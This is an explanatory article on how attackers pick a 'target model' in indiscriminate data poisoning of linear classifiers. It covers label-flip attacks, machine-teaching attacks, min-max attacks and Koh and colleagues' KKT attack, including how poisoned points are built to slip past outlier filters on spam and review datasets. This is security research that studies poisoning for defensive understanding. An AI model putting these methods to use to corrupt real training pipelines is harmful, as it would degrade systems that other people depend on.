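# Choosing the Target Model in Indiscriminate Data Poisoning

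## Indiscriminate poisoning and the idea of a target model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds corrupted examples to the training set, and the model trained on them behaves worse than it otherwise would. Spam filters are the standard example, because they retrain on mail that anyone can send. A spammer can send junk mail full of words that normally appear in legitimate messages. Once users label it as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter makes more mistakes on legitimate mail.

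Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise a model's error across the whole test distribution. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify a particular input, and from backdoor poisoning, which makes it misclassify any input carrying a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares indiscriminate poisoning to a denial-of-service attack.

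In some indiscriminate attacks, the attacker first picks a specific bad model, called the target model, and then builds poisoned data that makes training produce it. The word "target" causes some confusion because a model-targeted attack can have an entirely indiscriminate purpose. Its target is a vector of model parameters, whereas the target is a test sample in the targeted attacks that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*

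### Training as loss minimisation

A training example pairs a list of numbers $x$, called its features, with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ when there are two classes. For an email, the features might be word counts and the label spam or not spam. A linear classifier has a vector $\theta$ with one weight per feature, and it predicts the sign of the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$. Test error is the share of unseen examples for which the prediction is wrong.

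Error is awkward to minimise directly, because it changes in jumps as $\theta$ moves and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Trainers therefore minimise a loss, a penalty that depends on the margin $m = y\,\theta^\top x$. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and large when it is correct by a wide distance. Two losses recur in the poisoning literature:

- Hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, which support vector machines (SVMs) use. It is zero once the margin reaches 1 and grows in a straight line below that.
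- Logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which logistic regression uses. It has a similar shape without the corner, and never quite reaches zero.

Trainers usually add a regulariser, a charge for large weights that keeps the model from leaning too heavily on a few examples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the quantity that training minimises on a dataset $D$ as

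$$L(\theta; D)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regulariser. With either loss this function is convex, and the regulariser gives it a single lowest point. Training on a given dataset therefore has exactly one right answer, which makes linear models a convenient place to study poisoning.

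### What the attacker may do and know

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game. The attacker inspects $n$ clean examples and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones, the defender trains on the combined set, and the attacker's score is the test loss of the resulting model. The attacker may not edit or delete clean examples. They justify that limit by pointing out that systems constantly take in reviews and user feedback from outside, whereas an attacker would have to break into the system to change a stored record.

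The poison ratio $\epsilon$ is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. Some results instead use poisoned points as a share of all training data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses both measures and converts the ratio to the share with $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. The two are nearly equal when the ratio is small but differ more as it grows. A ratio of 3% is 2.9% of all training data, while a ratio of 100% is half of it.

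The attacker in this game also knows the clean data, the loss and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues give the attacker the test set too. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) concede in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that such knowledge may be unrealistic in many scenarios. Researchers assume it to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. Steinhardt and colleagues add that relying on secrecy is poor security practice, and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. An attacker without the real training data can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, and craft the poison against that model.

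*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) still makes this assumption, and even allows the attacker to see the parameter values at each training iteration. Error figures published under this assumption therefore describe very well-informed attackers, and an attacker who knows less should expect to do less damage. However, a better attack with the same knowledge might do more damage than these figures show.

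### One optimisation inside another

With these rules the attacker's task is

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,D_c\cup D_p),$$

subject to $|D_p|=\epsilon|D_c|$ and $D_p\subseteq\mathcal F$. Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned data, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the average loss on test data. $\mathcal F$ is the set of admissible points: those with pixel values in the permitted range, say, or those that a defender's outlier filter lets through. The vector $\hat\theta$ is the induced model, the one the victim actually gets. The attacker maximises over the data while the victim minimises over the parameters, so the literature calls the problem bilevel.

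Some formulations use a slightly different outer objective. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) maximise the total loss on the clean training data. They leave the regulariser out of the attacker's objective because it belongs to the defender's procedure.

The inner minimisation makes the problem hard to solve. Poisoned points affect test loss only through $\hat\theta$, which is the outcome of a whole training run. To find out what moving one poisoned point would achieve, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change. Koh and colleagues' gradient-based version, the influence attack, does this with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which takes a lot of computation at every step, and retrains the model as the points move. The nested problem is also non-convex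 even though training is convex, so the search can get stuck at a mediocre attack.

How much this matters for linear models is debatable. Costa and colleagues gave a global solver an hour for each of 128 runs, covering eight datasets and poison ratios from 5% to 20%, and the solver never certified that it had found the best possible attack. On the smallest dataset, with 64 training examples and three poisoned ones, the tightest bound still allowed for an attack with 9% more clean loss than the best one found. But a local solver, which offers no such guarantee, produced damaging attacks on most of the datasets, usually in under a second. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that in some conditions a heuristic that needs little compute can replace bilevel optimization for linear classifiers.

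### Fixing the model first

Suya and colleagues call attacks that raise the attacker's objective directly *objective-driven*, and contrast them with *model-targeted* attacks. A model-targeted attacker settles on the target $\theta^*$ before building any data. The remaining question is which poisoned points would make $\theta^*$ the minimiser of the training loss, and for a convex model calculus answers it. A point is the minimum of a smooth convex function exactly when the gradient there is zero. Taking the gradient of the training loss at $\theta^*$ and multiplying through by the number of examples, $(1+\epsilon)n$, gives

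$$\sum_{D_c}\nabla\ell(\theta^*;x,y)\;+\;\sum_{D_p}\nabla\ell(\theta^*;\tilde x,\tilde y)\;+\;(1+\epsilon)\,n\,\lambda\,\theta^*\;=\;0.$$

In words, the loss gradients of the clean and poisoned data, plus the regulariser's contribution, must cancel at the target. (Koh and colleagues omit the regulariser from their general formula and restore it for the SVM. The hinge loss has no gradient at its corner, where a subgradient takes its place.)

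With $\theta^*$ fixed, the clean-data sum and the regulariser term are constants, so the attacker can compute them once and look for poisoned points whose gradients cancel them, without retraining a model. Koh and colleagues search for the points that minimise the length of the total. They also prove that for two-class SVMs and logistic regression the attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, each repeated many times, provided that the admissible points of each class form a convex set and fractional copies are allowed. For the SVM, finding these points is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle once the attacker has decided how to split the poison between the classes. To reach 17% test error on a spam dataset, the model-targeted attack took 27 seconds and the influence attack took 286 minutes, even though the influence attack had the advantage of a graphics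 processor.

None of this determines which $\theta^*$ the attacker should aim for. The hard part is now choosing the target rather than building the data. Koh and colleagues chose a target heuristically, by training on flipped labels. Suya and colleagues studied how to reach a given target. They mostly borrowed that heuristic and left a full study of target selection to future work.

### Why a damaging target is hard to reach

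A useful target must have high test error. It must also be reachable, meaning that some admissible poisoned data of the allowed size satisfies the zero-gradient condition. Lu and colleagues use the same definition of reachability for neural networks, where a zero gradient no longer guarantees that training will settle at the target.

The condition limits which target models are reachable. When it is divided by $n$, the clean data and regulariser contribute a fixed vector that the poison must offset. The length of the poison's contribution is at most $\epsilon$ times that of the longest gradient any admissible point has at $\theta^*$. Under the hinge loss, a point's gradient is either zero or $-yx$, so it is never longer than the point. An image with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, has length at most $\sqrt{784}=28$, so a poison ratio of 3% can offset a vector of length at most 0.84. If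 the fixed vector at some target is longer than that, no choice of poison will produce the target at that ratio. Lu and colleagues later derived an exact threshold for some linear models.

A target model with higher test error tends to be harder to reach, because test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. A model that is wrong on much of the test set is usually wrong on much of the clean training set too, so its clean loss is high. Training selects the model with the lowest loss on the combined clean and poisoned data, and the clean model (the one trained without poison) is always a candidate. The poisoned points must therefore give the target a large enough advantage over the clean model to outweigh its higher loss on the clean points.

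For example, ignoring the regulariser, suppose the target's total clean loss is 500 higher than the clean model's, and no admissible point has a loss more than 5 lower under the target than under the clean model. The attacker then needs at least 100 poisoned points. With fewer, some other classifier always has a lower loss than the target, so training will not return the target. Suya and colleagues explain this in their proof of a more general bound.

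The conflict is only partial, because error and loss measure different things. Under the hinge loss, a clean example that the target narrowly misclassifies has a loss slightly above 1, while one with a margin of $-9$ has a loss of 10, yet each counts as one error. A target that makes many narrow mistakes can therefore have much higher test error than another with the same clean loss. Costa and colleagues found that on Spambase, a spam dataset, raising the poison ratio from 5% to 20% increased the attacker's objective, total clean loss, from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy stayed between 26 and 27 percentage points. An attacker would prefer the reverse, a target with more errors but little extra clean loss.

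### The recurring datasets

Four two-class datasets come up repeatedly in this work. Their sizes and the clean test errors of a linear SVM come from Koh and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test examples | Features | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1-7 | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
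| Enron | Spam and legitimate email | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

MNIST 1-7 uses raw pixel values between 0 and 1. The Dogfish features are outputs of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and Koh and colleagues let the attacker set them to any real number. Enron and IMDB use word counts, so a poisoned point must consist of non-negative whole numbers, though it doesn't have to correspond to readable text. Because the training sets differ in size, a poison ratio of 3% means 54 points on Dogfish and 750 on IMDB.

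The clean errors matter when comparing attacks because a 15% test error would be a severe result on MNIST 1-7 but a mild one on IMDB. They also vary a little between research groups. Suya and colleagues' own clean SVMs had test errors of 1.1% on MNIST 1-7 and 1.5% on Dogfish.

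## Early attacks: flipped labels and targets fixed in advance (2011–2017)

Several early poisoning attacks on SVMs changed only the labels of training examples, which an attacker can do wherever users supply the labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a collaborative spam filter, where anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail. These attacks alter existing examples instead of adding new ones, so papers report the share of labels flipped rather than a poison ratio.

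### Choosing which labels to flip

The attacker can flip a limited number of labels and looks for the combination that makes the retrained SVM err most. Checking every combination is infeasible. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried it for 20 flips among 300 examples, which allows more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Researchers therefore used heuristics instead.

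In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) chose at random which labels to flip, but favoured examples that an SVM trained on the original labels classified correctly by a wide margin. Such an example has zero hinge loss and no influence on that SVM. Flipping its label makes its loss large, and training moves the boundary to reduce it. They also favoured flips that would rotate the boundary in a common direction. They generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that caused the most error.

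Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the sampling with an optimisation called ALFA, short for Adversarial Label Flips Attack. Let $\theta_c$ be the clean model, $D'$ the training set with some labels flipped, and $\theta'$ the model trained on $D'$. ALFA looks for the flips that minimise

$$\gamma\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\bigl[\ell(\theta';x,y)-\ell(\theta_c;x,y)\bigr]+\lVert\theta'\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the loss against the regulariser. The bracket is most negative for labels that the clean model fits badly and the new model fits well. A model that fits many wrong labels well must fit the corresponding correct labels badly, so it should also do badly on test data.

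The algorithm alternates between training an SVM on the current flipped labels and choosing the flips that lower the objective most for that SVM. It allows fractional flips and rounds them at the end. It usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds, which took about three seconds for 300 examples. The first round has no retrained SVM, so when all flips use the same amount of the attack budget, it picks the examples classified correctly by the largest margins. Later rounds adjust that choice based on how the SVM changes when retrained.

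Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler rules: flipping labels at random, flipping those of the examples nearest the boundary first, and flipping those of the furthest first. The table gives test errors on synthetic data after flipping 20 of the 100 training labels. The RBF kernel lets an SVM draw curved boundaries.

| Data and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
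|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

ALFA's advantage was less consistent on real data. On ten datasets with 200 training examples each, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured the share of labels an attacker must flip to raise test error to 50%, the level of random guessing. With the RBF kernel, ALFA had to flip between 2% and 22% of the labels, always less than the other rules. With a linear SVM, it had to flip between 17% and 44%, and furthest-first needed fewer flips on four of the ten datasets and the same number on a fifth. They conclude that ALFA needs the fewest flips for both kernels, but their own figures for linear SVMs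 don't support this.

An attacker who controls a few percent of the data can't flip labels on that scale. Two later papers, one by Steinhardt and colleagues and one by Koh and colleagues, tested label flipping as an addition-only attack, in which the attacker inserts copies of real examples with the opposite label. Steinhardt and colleagues found it too weak against a defender who filters outliers. Koh and colleagues, who let the attacker flip examples from the test set, also found it much less effective than attacks that control the features. They concluded that an attacker facing such filters seems to need to control the features to do much damage with few points.

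ALFA produces a bad model, the $\theta'$ of its last round, but the attacker does not choose this model beforehand. The search finds it together with the label flips.

### A target taken from the attacker's wish

The idea of choosing the target model in advance came from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015) defines in *Machine Teaching* as finding an optimal training set for a given learning algorithm and target model, much as a teacher designs lessons so that a student learns something specific. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) puts an attacker in the teacher's place. Suya and colleagues credit Mei and Zhu with bringing the target model into poisoning.

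Mei and Zhu's attacker minimises the sum of two terms. The first, the attacker's risk, measures how far the learned model is from the desired one. The second, the attacker's effort, measures how much the data have changed. For SVMs and logistic regression they let the attacker change the features of every training example but none of the labels, and write the objective as

$$\min_{X}\;\tfrac12\lVert \hat w(X)-w^*\rVert^2+\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert X-X_0\rVert^2.$$

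Here $w^*$ is the vector of target weights, $X_0$ and $X$ are the original and altered features, $\hat w(X)$ is the weight vector that training produces from $X$, and $c$ controls how heavily changes to the data are penalized.

This is still a bilevel problem, but for a convex learner the zero-gradient condition can stand in for the training run. (Its general form, which also covers constraints, is called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions.) For logistic regression with regulariser strength $\mu$ and an intercept $b$, the condition on the weights is

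$$-\sum_i\bigl(1-\sigma(y_ih_i)\bigr)\,y_ix_i+\mu w=0,\qquad h_i=w^\top x_i+b,$$

where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Substituting this equation for the inner problem leaves a single minimisation with a constraint.

The equation also gives the attacker a direction in which to change the data. If $f(w,X)$ is its left-hand side, then differentiating $f=0$ gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial X}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial X}.$$

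This shows how the trained weights would shift if the features shifted slightly. The attacker moves the features in the direction that lowers the objective, retrains the model, and repeats.

Mei and Zhu apply this condition at the current model, whereas Koh and colleagues later applied it at the target. In Mei and Zhu's method, the target enters only through the distance term, so the search can end before it reaches $w^*$, because the penalty for further changes outweighs the reduction in distance or because the search has reached a local optimum. Mei and Zhu stated that their SVM problem was convex, which would have ruled out poor local optima, but Steinhardt and colleagues report that the pair later told them this was incorrect.

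One of Mei and Zhu's examples uses Spambase, with 4,601 emails and 57 features. The attacker wants a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps to identify spam. To get $w^*$, Mei and Zhu set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email, trained a model on the result and used its weights. The weight on "credit" was zero, and the others were similar to the clean model's. The attack then reduced the distance between the learned weights and $w^*$ to zero with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for using the zeroed-out emails themselves as training data. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate email until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

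The attacker could certainly reach this target, because they may edit every email and the zeroed-out emails already form a training set that produces it. An attacker who can only add a few points to a fixed clean dataset cannot be sure that their target is reachable.

The target also came directly from what the attacker wanted. In the other examples, one attacker wants alcohol to look like the only feature that matters for wine quality, and another wants to hide the warming trend in a century of ice records from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. For the wine target, Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines by alcohol content alone and trained an SVM on those labels. They did not search for a model with high test error in any of these cases, and they report distance and effort rather than error. A spam filter that ignores one word and otherwise resembles the clean filter would probably make few extra mistakes.

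### Replacing test loss with training loss

Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 attack does aim for overall damage, and it has no target model. It avoids the bilevel problem by changing what the attacker maximises. They first replace average test loss with average loss on the clean training data. This is reasonable for an indiscriminate attack if the training set is large and the model doesn't overfit. They then add the loss on the poisoned points, which can't lower the total because losses are never negative:

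$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{D_c\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The right-hand side is what the victim minimises, apart from the limit on the size of the weights. The attacker now maximises the same function that the victim minimises, which makes this a saddle-point problem, the kind with a "max" and a "min" over one function. Swapping their order gives

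$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right].$$

For any fixed model, the most harmful choice by this measure is to put all the poison on the single admissible point with the highest loss. The expression in brackets is convex in $\theta$ when the loss is, even if the admissible points are discrete, as word counts are. The attack follows from minimising it step by step:

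1. Find the admissible point with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the poisoned set.
2. Move the model a small step downhill on the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the loss on that point.
3. Repeat until the set holds $\epsilon n$ points.

For an SVM, the highest-loss point is the one with the most negative margin. With continuous features, the attacker can find it by solving one convex problem for each label. (The same calculation yields an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack, which a later section takes up.)

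Steinhardt and colleagues tested the attack against a filter that is given the true average of each class and discards points too far from it. On IMDB, 3% poison raised test error from 12% to 23%. On MNIST 1-7 and Dogfish, no attack they tried brought test error above 4%, even with 30% poison. Their attack still did consistently better than label flipping and gradient descent in that setting.

The attack's weakness is that its objective includes the loss on the poisoned points. Suppose the poison ratio is 3%, each poisoned point has a loss of 5 under the trained model, and the average clean loss is 0.05. The poison contributes $0.03\times5=0.15$ to a total of 0.20, so three quarters of the loss the attacker has maximised comes from the poisoned points. The model still fits the clean data well, and test error barely rises. With so few poisoned points, training can minimise total loss by leaving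 them unfitted. Steinhardt and colleagues saw a sign of this on the two image datasets, where the trained model fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small poison ratios.

Points that the model leaves unfitted are also easy to detect. Koh and colleagues ran the attack on Enron with 3% poison, after improving how it handles word counts. When the defender trained on all the data, discarded the worst-fitted 5% of each class and then retrained, test error rose only to 10.0%, from 2.9% without poison. Because of this filtering, the result doesn't show how much harm the unfitted points would do if they stayed in the training set. The 23% error on IMDB also shows that a small budget doesn't always make the attack fail. Koh and colleagues later improved the attack by requiring the poisoned points to have low loss under a target model.

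### Why these attacks left a gap

The main alternative was to follow the gradient of the victim's error. *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced this approach for SVMs and reported that it reliably found good local maxima. Later comparisons were less favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues thought their gradient baseline was getting stuck in poor local optima. Koh and colleagues adapted the standard gradient attack to evade filters, but it never raised test error on Enron above 10% with up to 3% poison.

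Besides getting stuck in local optima, the gradient attack searched in poor directions because the second derivative of the hinge loss is zero almost everywhere. After Koh and colleagues smoothed the loss, concentrated the poison on two points and rounded word counts more carefully, the attack reached 21%. It remained slow, though, and could still get stuck.

Fixing a target would avoid much of this search, but Mei and Zhu's method accepts any weight vector as a target and does not identify which ones would raise test error. Koh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attackers generally did not know which parameters would be both effective and realizable.

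## Training on flipped labels to find a target (2018)

Koh and colleagues found their targets, which they call "decoy parameters", by training a model on flipped labels. Earlier attackers had flipped labels in the victim's training data. In this attack, the victim never sees the flipped labels. The attacker uses them only to train a bad model, and then builds different poisoned points that steer the victim's training towards that model.

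The recipe trains the target model on test examples with the wrong labels to give it high test error, and keeps all the clean data in the training set to make the target reachable.

### The recipe

1. Train the clean model $\theta_c$ on the clean data $D_c$.
2. Compute the clean model's loss on each test example, and select the examples whose loss exceeds a threshold.
3. Flip the labels of the selected examples.
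4. Add $r$ copies of each flipped example to the clean data.
5. Train a model on the enlarged dataset. Its parameters are the target $\theta^*$.

The flipped examples, counting every copy, form a set $D_f$. A model that fits them well must do badly on the same examples with their true labels. Under the hinge loss, an example with margin $m$ has a loss of $\max(0,1-m)$ with its true label and $\max(0,1+m)$ with the flipped one, and the two add up to at least 2. If the target has an average loss of 0.1 on the flipped examples, its average loss on the originals is at least 1.9. It also misclassifies every original whose flipped version has a loss below 1.

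The target does not have to fit all of the flipped examples, and it usually can't, because fitting them conflicts with fitting the clean data. How well it fits them depends on the threshold and on $r$.

### Why the target's clean loss stays low

Koh and colleagues give an informal argument that a target made this way will not fit the clean data much worse than the clean model does. It starts from the fact that $\theta^*$ minimises the training loss on the clean and flipped data together. Its total loss there can't be higher than the clean model's:

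$$|D_c|\,L(\theta^*;D_c)+|D_f|\,L(\theta^*;D_f)\;\le\;|D_c|\,L(\theta_c;D_c)+|D_f|\,L(\theta_c;D_f).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss plus the regulariser, the same quantity that the victim minimises. It is never negative, so removing the second term on the left keeps the inequality true. Dividing by $|D_c|$ then gives

$$L(\theta^*;D_c)\;\le\;L(\theta_c;D_c)+\frac{|D_f|}{|D_c|}\,L(\theta_c;D_f).$$

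In an invented example, the clean model has an average loss of 0.08 on the clean data and 0.4 on the flipped examples, and there are 3% as many flipped examples as clean ones. The target's average clean loss is then at most $0.08+0.03\times0.4=0.092$, and at least 0.08 because no model fits the clean data better than the clean model.

The poison only has to offset this small increase in clean loss. In this example, ignoring the regulariser, a 3% poison ratio would require the average poisoned point's loss to be at least $0.012/0.03=0.4$ lower under the target than under the clean model. That is not a demanding requirement, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the target is reachable.

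The attacker obtains the target by training on the clean data together with the flipped examples, so the flipped examples are themselves a poisoned dataset that produces it. If they pass the victim's filters, the target is guaranteed to be reachable at a poison ratio of $|D_f|/|D_c|$. At a lower ratio, the attacker has to find a smaller set of points that produces the same target, and such a set may not exist.

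The argument gives no lower bound on the target's test error. If there are few flipped examples, training may not fit them and may return a model close to the clean one. The argument is also weaker when there are many flipped examples or when the clean model fits them badly. With as many flipped examples as clean ones, the bound in the example above rises from 0.092 to 0.48.

### Which test examples to flip

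The bound is tight only if the clean model has a low loss on the flipped examples, so it matters which ones the attacker selects. The published descriptions conflict. The algorithm in the 2018 preprint selects test examples with a high loss under their original labels. In the experiments section, the attacker instead adds copies of each test example "whose flipped label has loss greater than" the threshold, and Koh and colleagues kept that wording in the 2022 journal version.

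The two rules select nearly opposite examples. An email with a margin of $-0.5$, which the clean model misclassifies, has a hinge loss of 1.5 with its true label and 0.5 with the flipped one. An email with a margin of 2, which the clean model classifies correctly by a wide margin, has losses of 0 and 3, respectively. The rule that uses the original label selects the first email, and the rule that uses the flipped label selects the second.

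The supporting argument depends on the selected points having a high loss under their original labels. Koh and colleagues explain that the last term of the bound should be small because points with a high loss before the flip probably have a low loss after it. If the flipped examples in the invented case had an average loss of 3 instead of 0.4, the bound would be 0.17, about double the clean model's loss. Selecting points by their high loss under the flipped label, which resembles the furthest-first rule that Xiao and colleagues tested, might still produce a damaging target. But the bound would then offer little assurance that an attacker could reach the target with few poisoned points.

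The thresholds used on Enron also fit the original-label reading slightly better. They range from the 5th to the 55th percentile of the loss on the flipped test set. The examples below these thresholds have a high original loss and make up 5% to 55% of the test set. The examples above them make up 45% to 95%, which is hard to reconcile with the argument's assumption that the flipped set can be small. This evidence is only indirect, and the rest of this section follows the reading that the argument requires.

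On that reading, some of the flipped examples add no new errors. The clean SVM misclassifies 2.9% of Enron's 1,035 test emails, or about 30. The worst-fitted 5% of the test set is about 52 emails, so it consists of those 30 and about 22 that the model classifies correctly by the narrowest margins. Turning all 22 into errors would raise test error by only about two percentage points. A looser threshold includes more emails that the clean model classifies correctly, which allows a more damaging target but makes the flipped set harder to fit.

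Starting with the examples that have the narrowest margins also suits an attacker who wants many errors with little extra loss, because the boundary has to move less to misclassify them.

### Copies as a weight

Adding $r$ copies of an example has the same effect on training as multiplying its loss by $r$. If the attacker selects $k$ of the test examples and there are $n$ clean ones, the recipe minimises

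$$A(\theta)+w\,B(\theta),\qquad w=\frac{rk}{n},$$

where $A$ is the average loss on the clean data and $B$ the average loss on the selected examples with flipped labels, each including the regulariser. The recipe is therefore a compromise between two goals, and $w$ sets the exchange rate between them.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the attacker had only two models to choose from. The first has a clean loss of 0.08 and a flipped loss of 0.40. The second has a clean loss of 0.12 and a flipped loss of 0.10. At $w=0.05$ the first has the lower total, 0.10 against 0.125. At $w=0.2$ the second does, 0.14 against 0.16. The totals are equal at $w=0.04/0.30\approx0.13$. With 52 flipped emails and Enron's 4,137 clean ones, $w$ reaches that value between 10 and 11 copies of the flipped emails.

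With all linear models available, raising $w$ moves the target along a curve instead of making it jump. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the targets for weights $w_1<w_2$. Each has the lowest total for its own weight, so

$$A(\theta_1)+w_1B(\theta_1)\le A(\theta_2)+w_1B(\theta_2),\qquad A(\theta_2)+w_2B(\theta_2)\le A(\theta_1)+w_2B(\theta_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_2-w_1)\bigl(B(\theta_2)-B(\theta_1)\bigr)\le0$. So the flipped loss can't rise as the weight grows, and by the first inequality, the clean loss can't fall.

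Every target on the curve is efficient, meaning that no other model has both a lower clean loss and a lower flipped loss. Because both losses are convex, every efficient model except those at the ends of the curve is the target for some weight. An attacker who uses whole numbers of copies can reach only separate points on the curve, while one who weighted the examples directly could choose any point. Changing the threshold changes $B$ and gives a different curve.

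Efficiency here concerns the loss on the flipped examples, whereas the attacker cares about error on the whole test set. The two are related, but a target might lower the flipped loss by fitting a few examples better without misclassifying any more of them. The attacker also can't tell in advance which threshold and weight will work best, so they try many.

### Searching over candidates

On Enron, Koh and colleagues combined nine values of $r$ (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 25 and 33) with 11 thresholds to get 99 candidate targets. They dropped every candidate that had both lower test error and higher training loss than some other candidate, which left 48. For example, a target with 18% test error and a training loss of 0.20 would be dropped if another had 20% test error and a loss of 0.15.

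On IMDB they used five values of $r$, from 1 to 5, and six thresholds. Of the 30 combinations, 18 remained after pruning. They kept the number lower because IMDB is larger and each attack on it takes longer.

The pruning removes targets that look worse on both counts, but it leaves mild targets with a low training loss and drastic ones with a high loss, without a way to choose between them. It also doesn't show whether a 3% poison ratio is enough to reach a candidate.

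Most candidates on Enron involved far more flipped data than that. On the original-label reading, the flipped set ranged from 1.3% to about 450% of the size of the clean data, and only three of the 99 combinations stayed within 3%. On IMDB, where the test set is as large as the training set, even the smallest flipped set was 10% of the clean data. To reach nearly all of these targets, the attacker would need a few specially designed points to have the same effect as the recipe's many flipped examples.

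For each surviving target, Koh and colleagues ran their two-point model-targeted attack, which they call the KKT attack after the optimality conditions it relies on. With $x_+$ as the positively labelled point and $x_-$ as the negatively labelled one, the attack on an SVM minimises

$$\bigl\lVert\,g-\epsilon_+x_++\epsilon_-x_-\,\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad \epsilon_++\epsilon_-=\epsilon,$$

where $g$ is the combined gradient of the clean loss and the regulariser at the target, per clean example, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the poison ratios of the two classes.

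The points must pass the victim's filters, and their margins under the target must be at most 1, or they would not influence the model. Their loss under the target must also stay below a limit, so that a victim who discards badly fitted points will keep them. This last condition depends on a model that the victim has not trained yet, so an attacker without a target has no simple way to impose it. A target lets the attacker check it beforehand, assuming the trained model will end up close to the target.

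Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the 3% between the classes, from all positive to all negative. That makes 336 convex problems for the 48 targets on Enron and 126 for the 18 targets on IMDB. They kept the target whose attack led to the highest test loss. The attacks did not have to reach their targets exactly, and aiming for an unreachable target could sometimes do more damage than reaching a milder one.

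Lu and colleagues later refined the KKT attack into Gradient Canceling, and Suya and colleagues used an adaptive version of the flipped-label recipe. Both are discussed in later sections.

### Results at a 3% poison ratio

The victim in these experiments is a linear SVM whose owner first removes the most unusual 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues tried five measures of what counts as unusual:

- distance from the class average;
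- distance from it along the line joining the two class averages;
- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- distance from the low-dimensional space that contains most of the data;
- distance to the nearest neighbours.

They built each attack to get past all five filters, then tested it against each filter separately. They judged it by the lowest error it caused, so the table shows each attack's result against the filter that worked best against it. The IMDB results for the two attacks with a target come from the preprint by Koh and colleagues.

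| Attack | Target model? | Enron test error | IMDB test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| Influence | No | 18.3% | Not run |
| KKT | Yes | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max, improved | Yes | 23.7% | 29.2% |

The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB. On Enron it fell short of the KKT attack by 4.2 percentage points, or about 43 of the 1,035 test emails.

This gap is weak evidence about the value of the target itself, because the two attacks differ in other ways. The influence attack is prone to local optima, and it relies on the concentration of its points to get past the loss filter, without explicitly limiting their loss. The 18.3% figure also comes from a version that estimates the filters once, from the clean data. When Koh and colleagues updated the filters as the influence attack moved its poisoned points, the test error it caused rose by a few percentage points,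 which would close much of the gap. They tested this change on the influence attack, so its effect on the KKT attack is unclear.

The advantage in speed is much larger than the advantage in damage. The speed also makes the search over targets possible, since an attacker who needed hours for each candidate could not try 48 of them.

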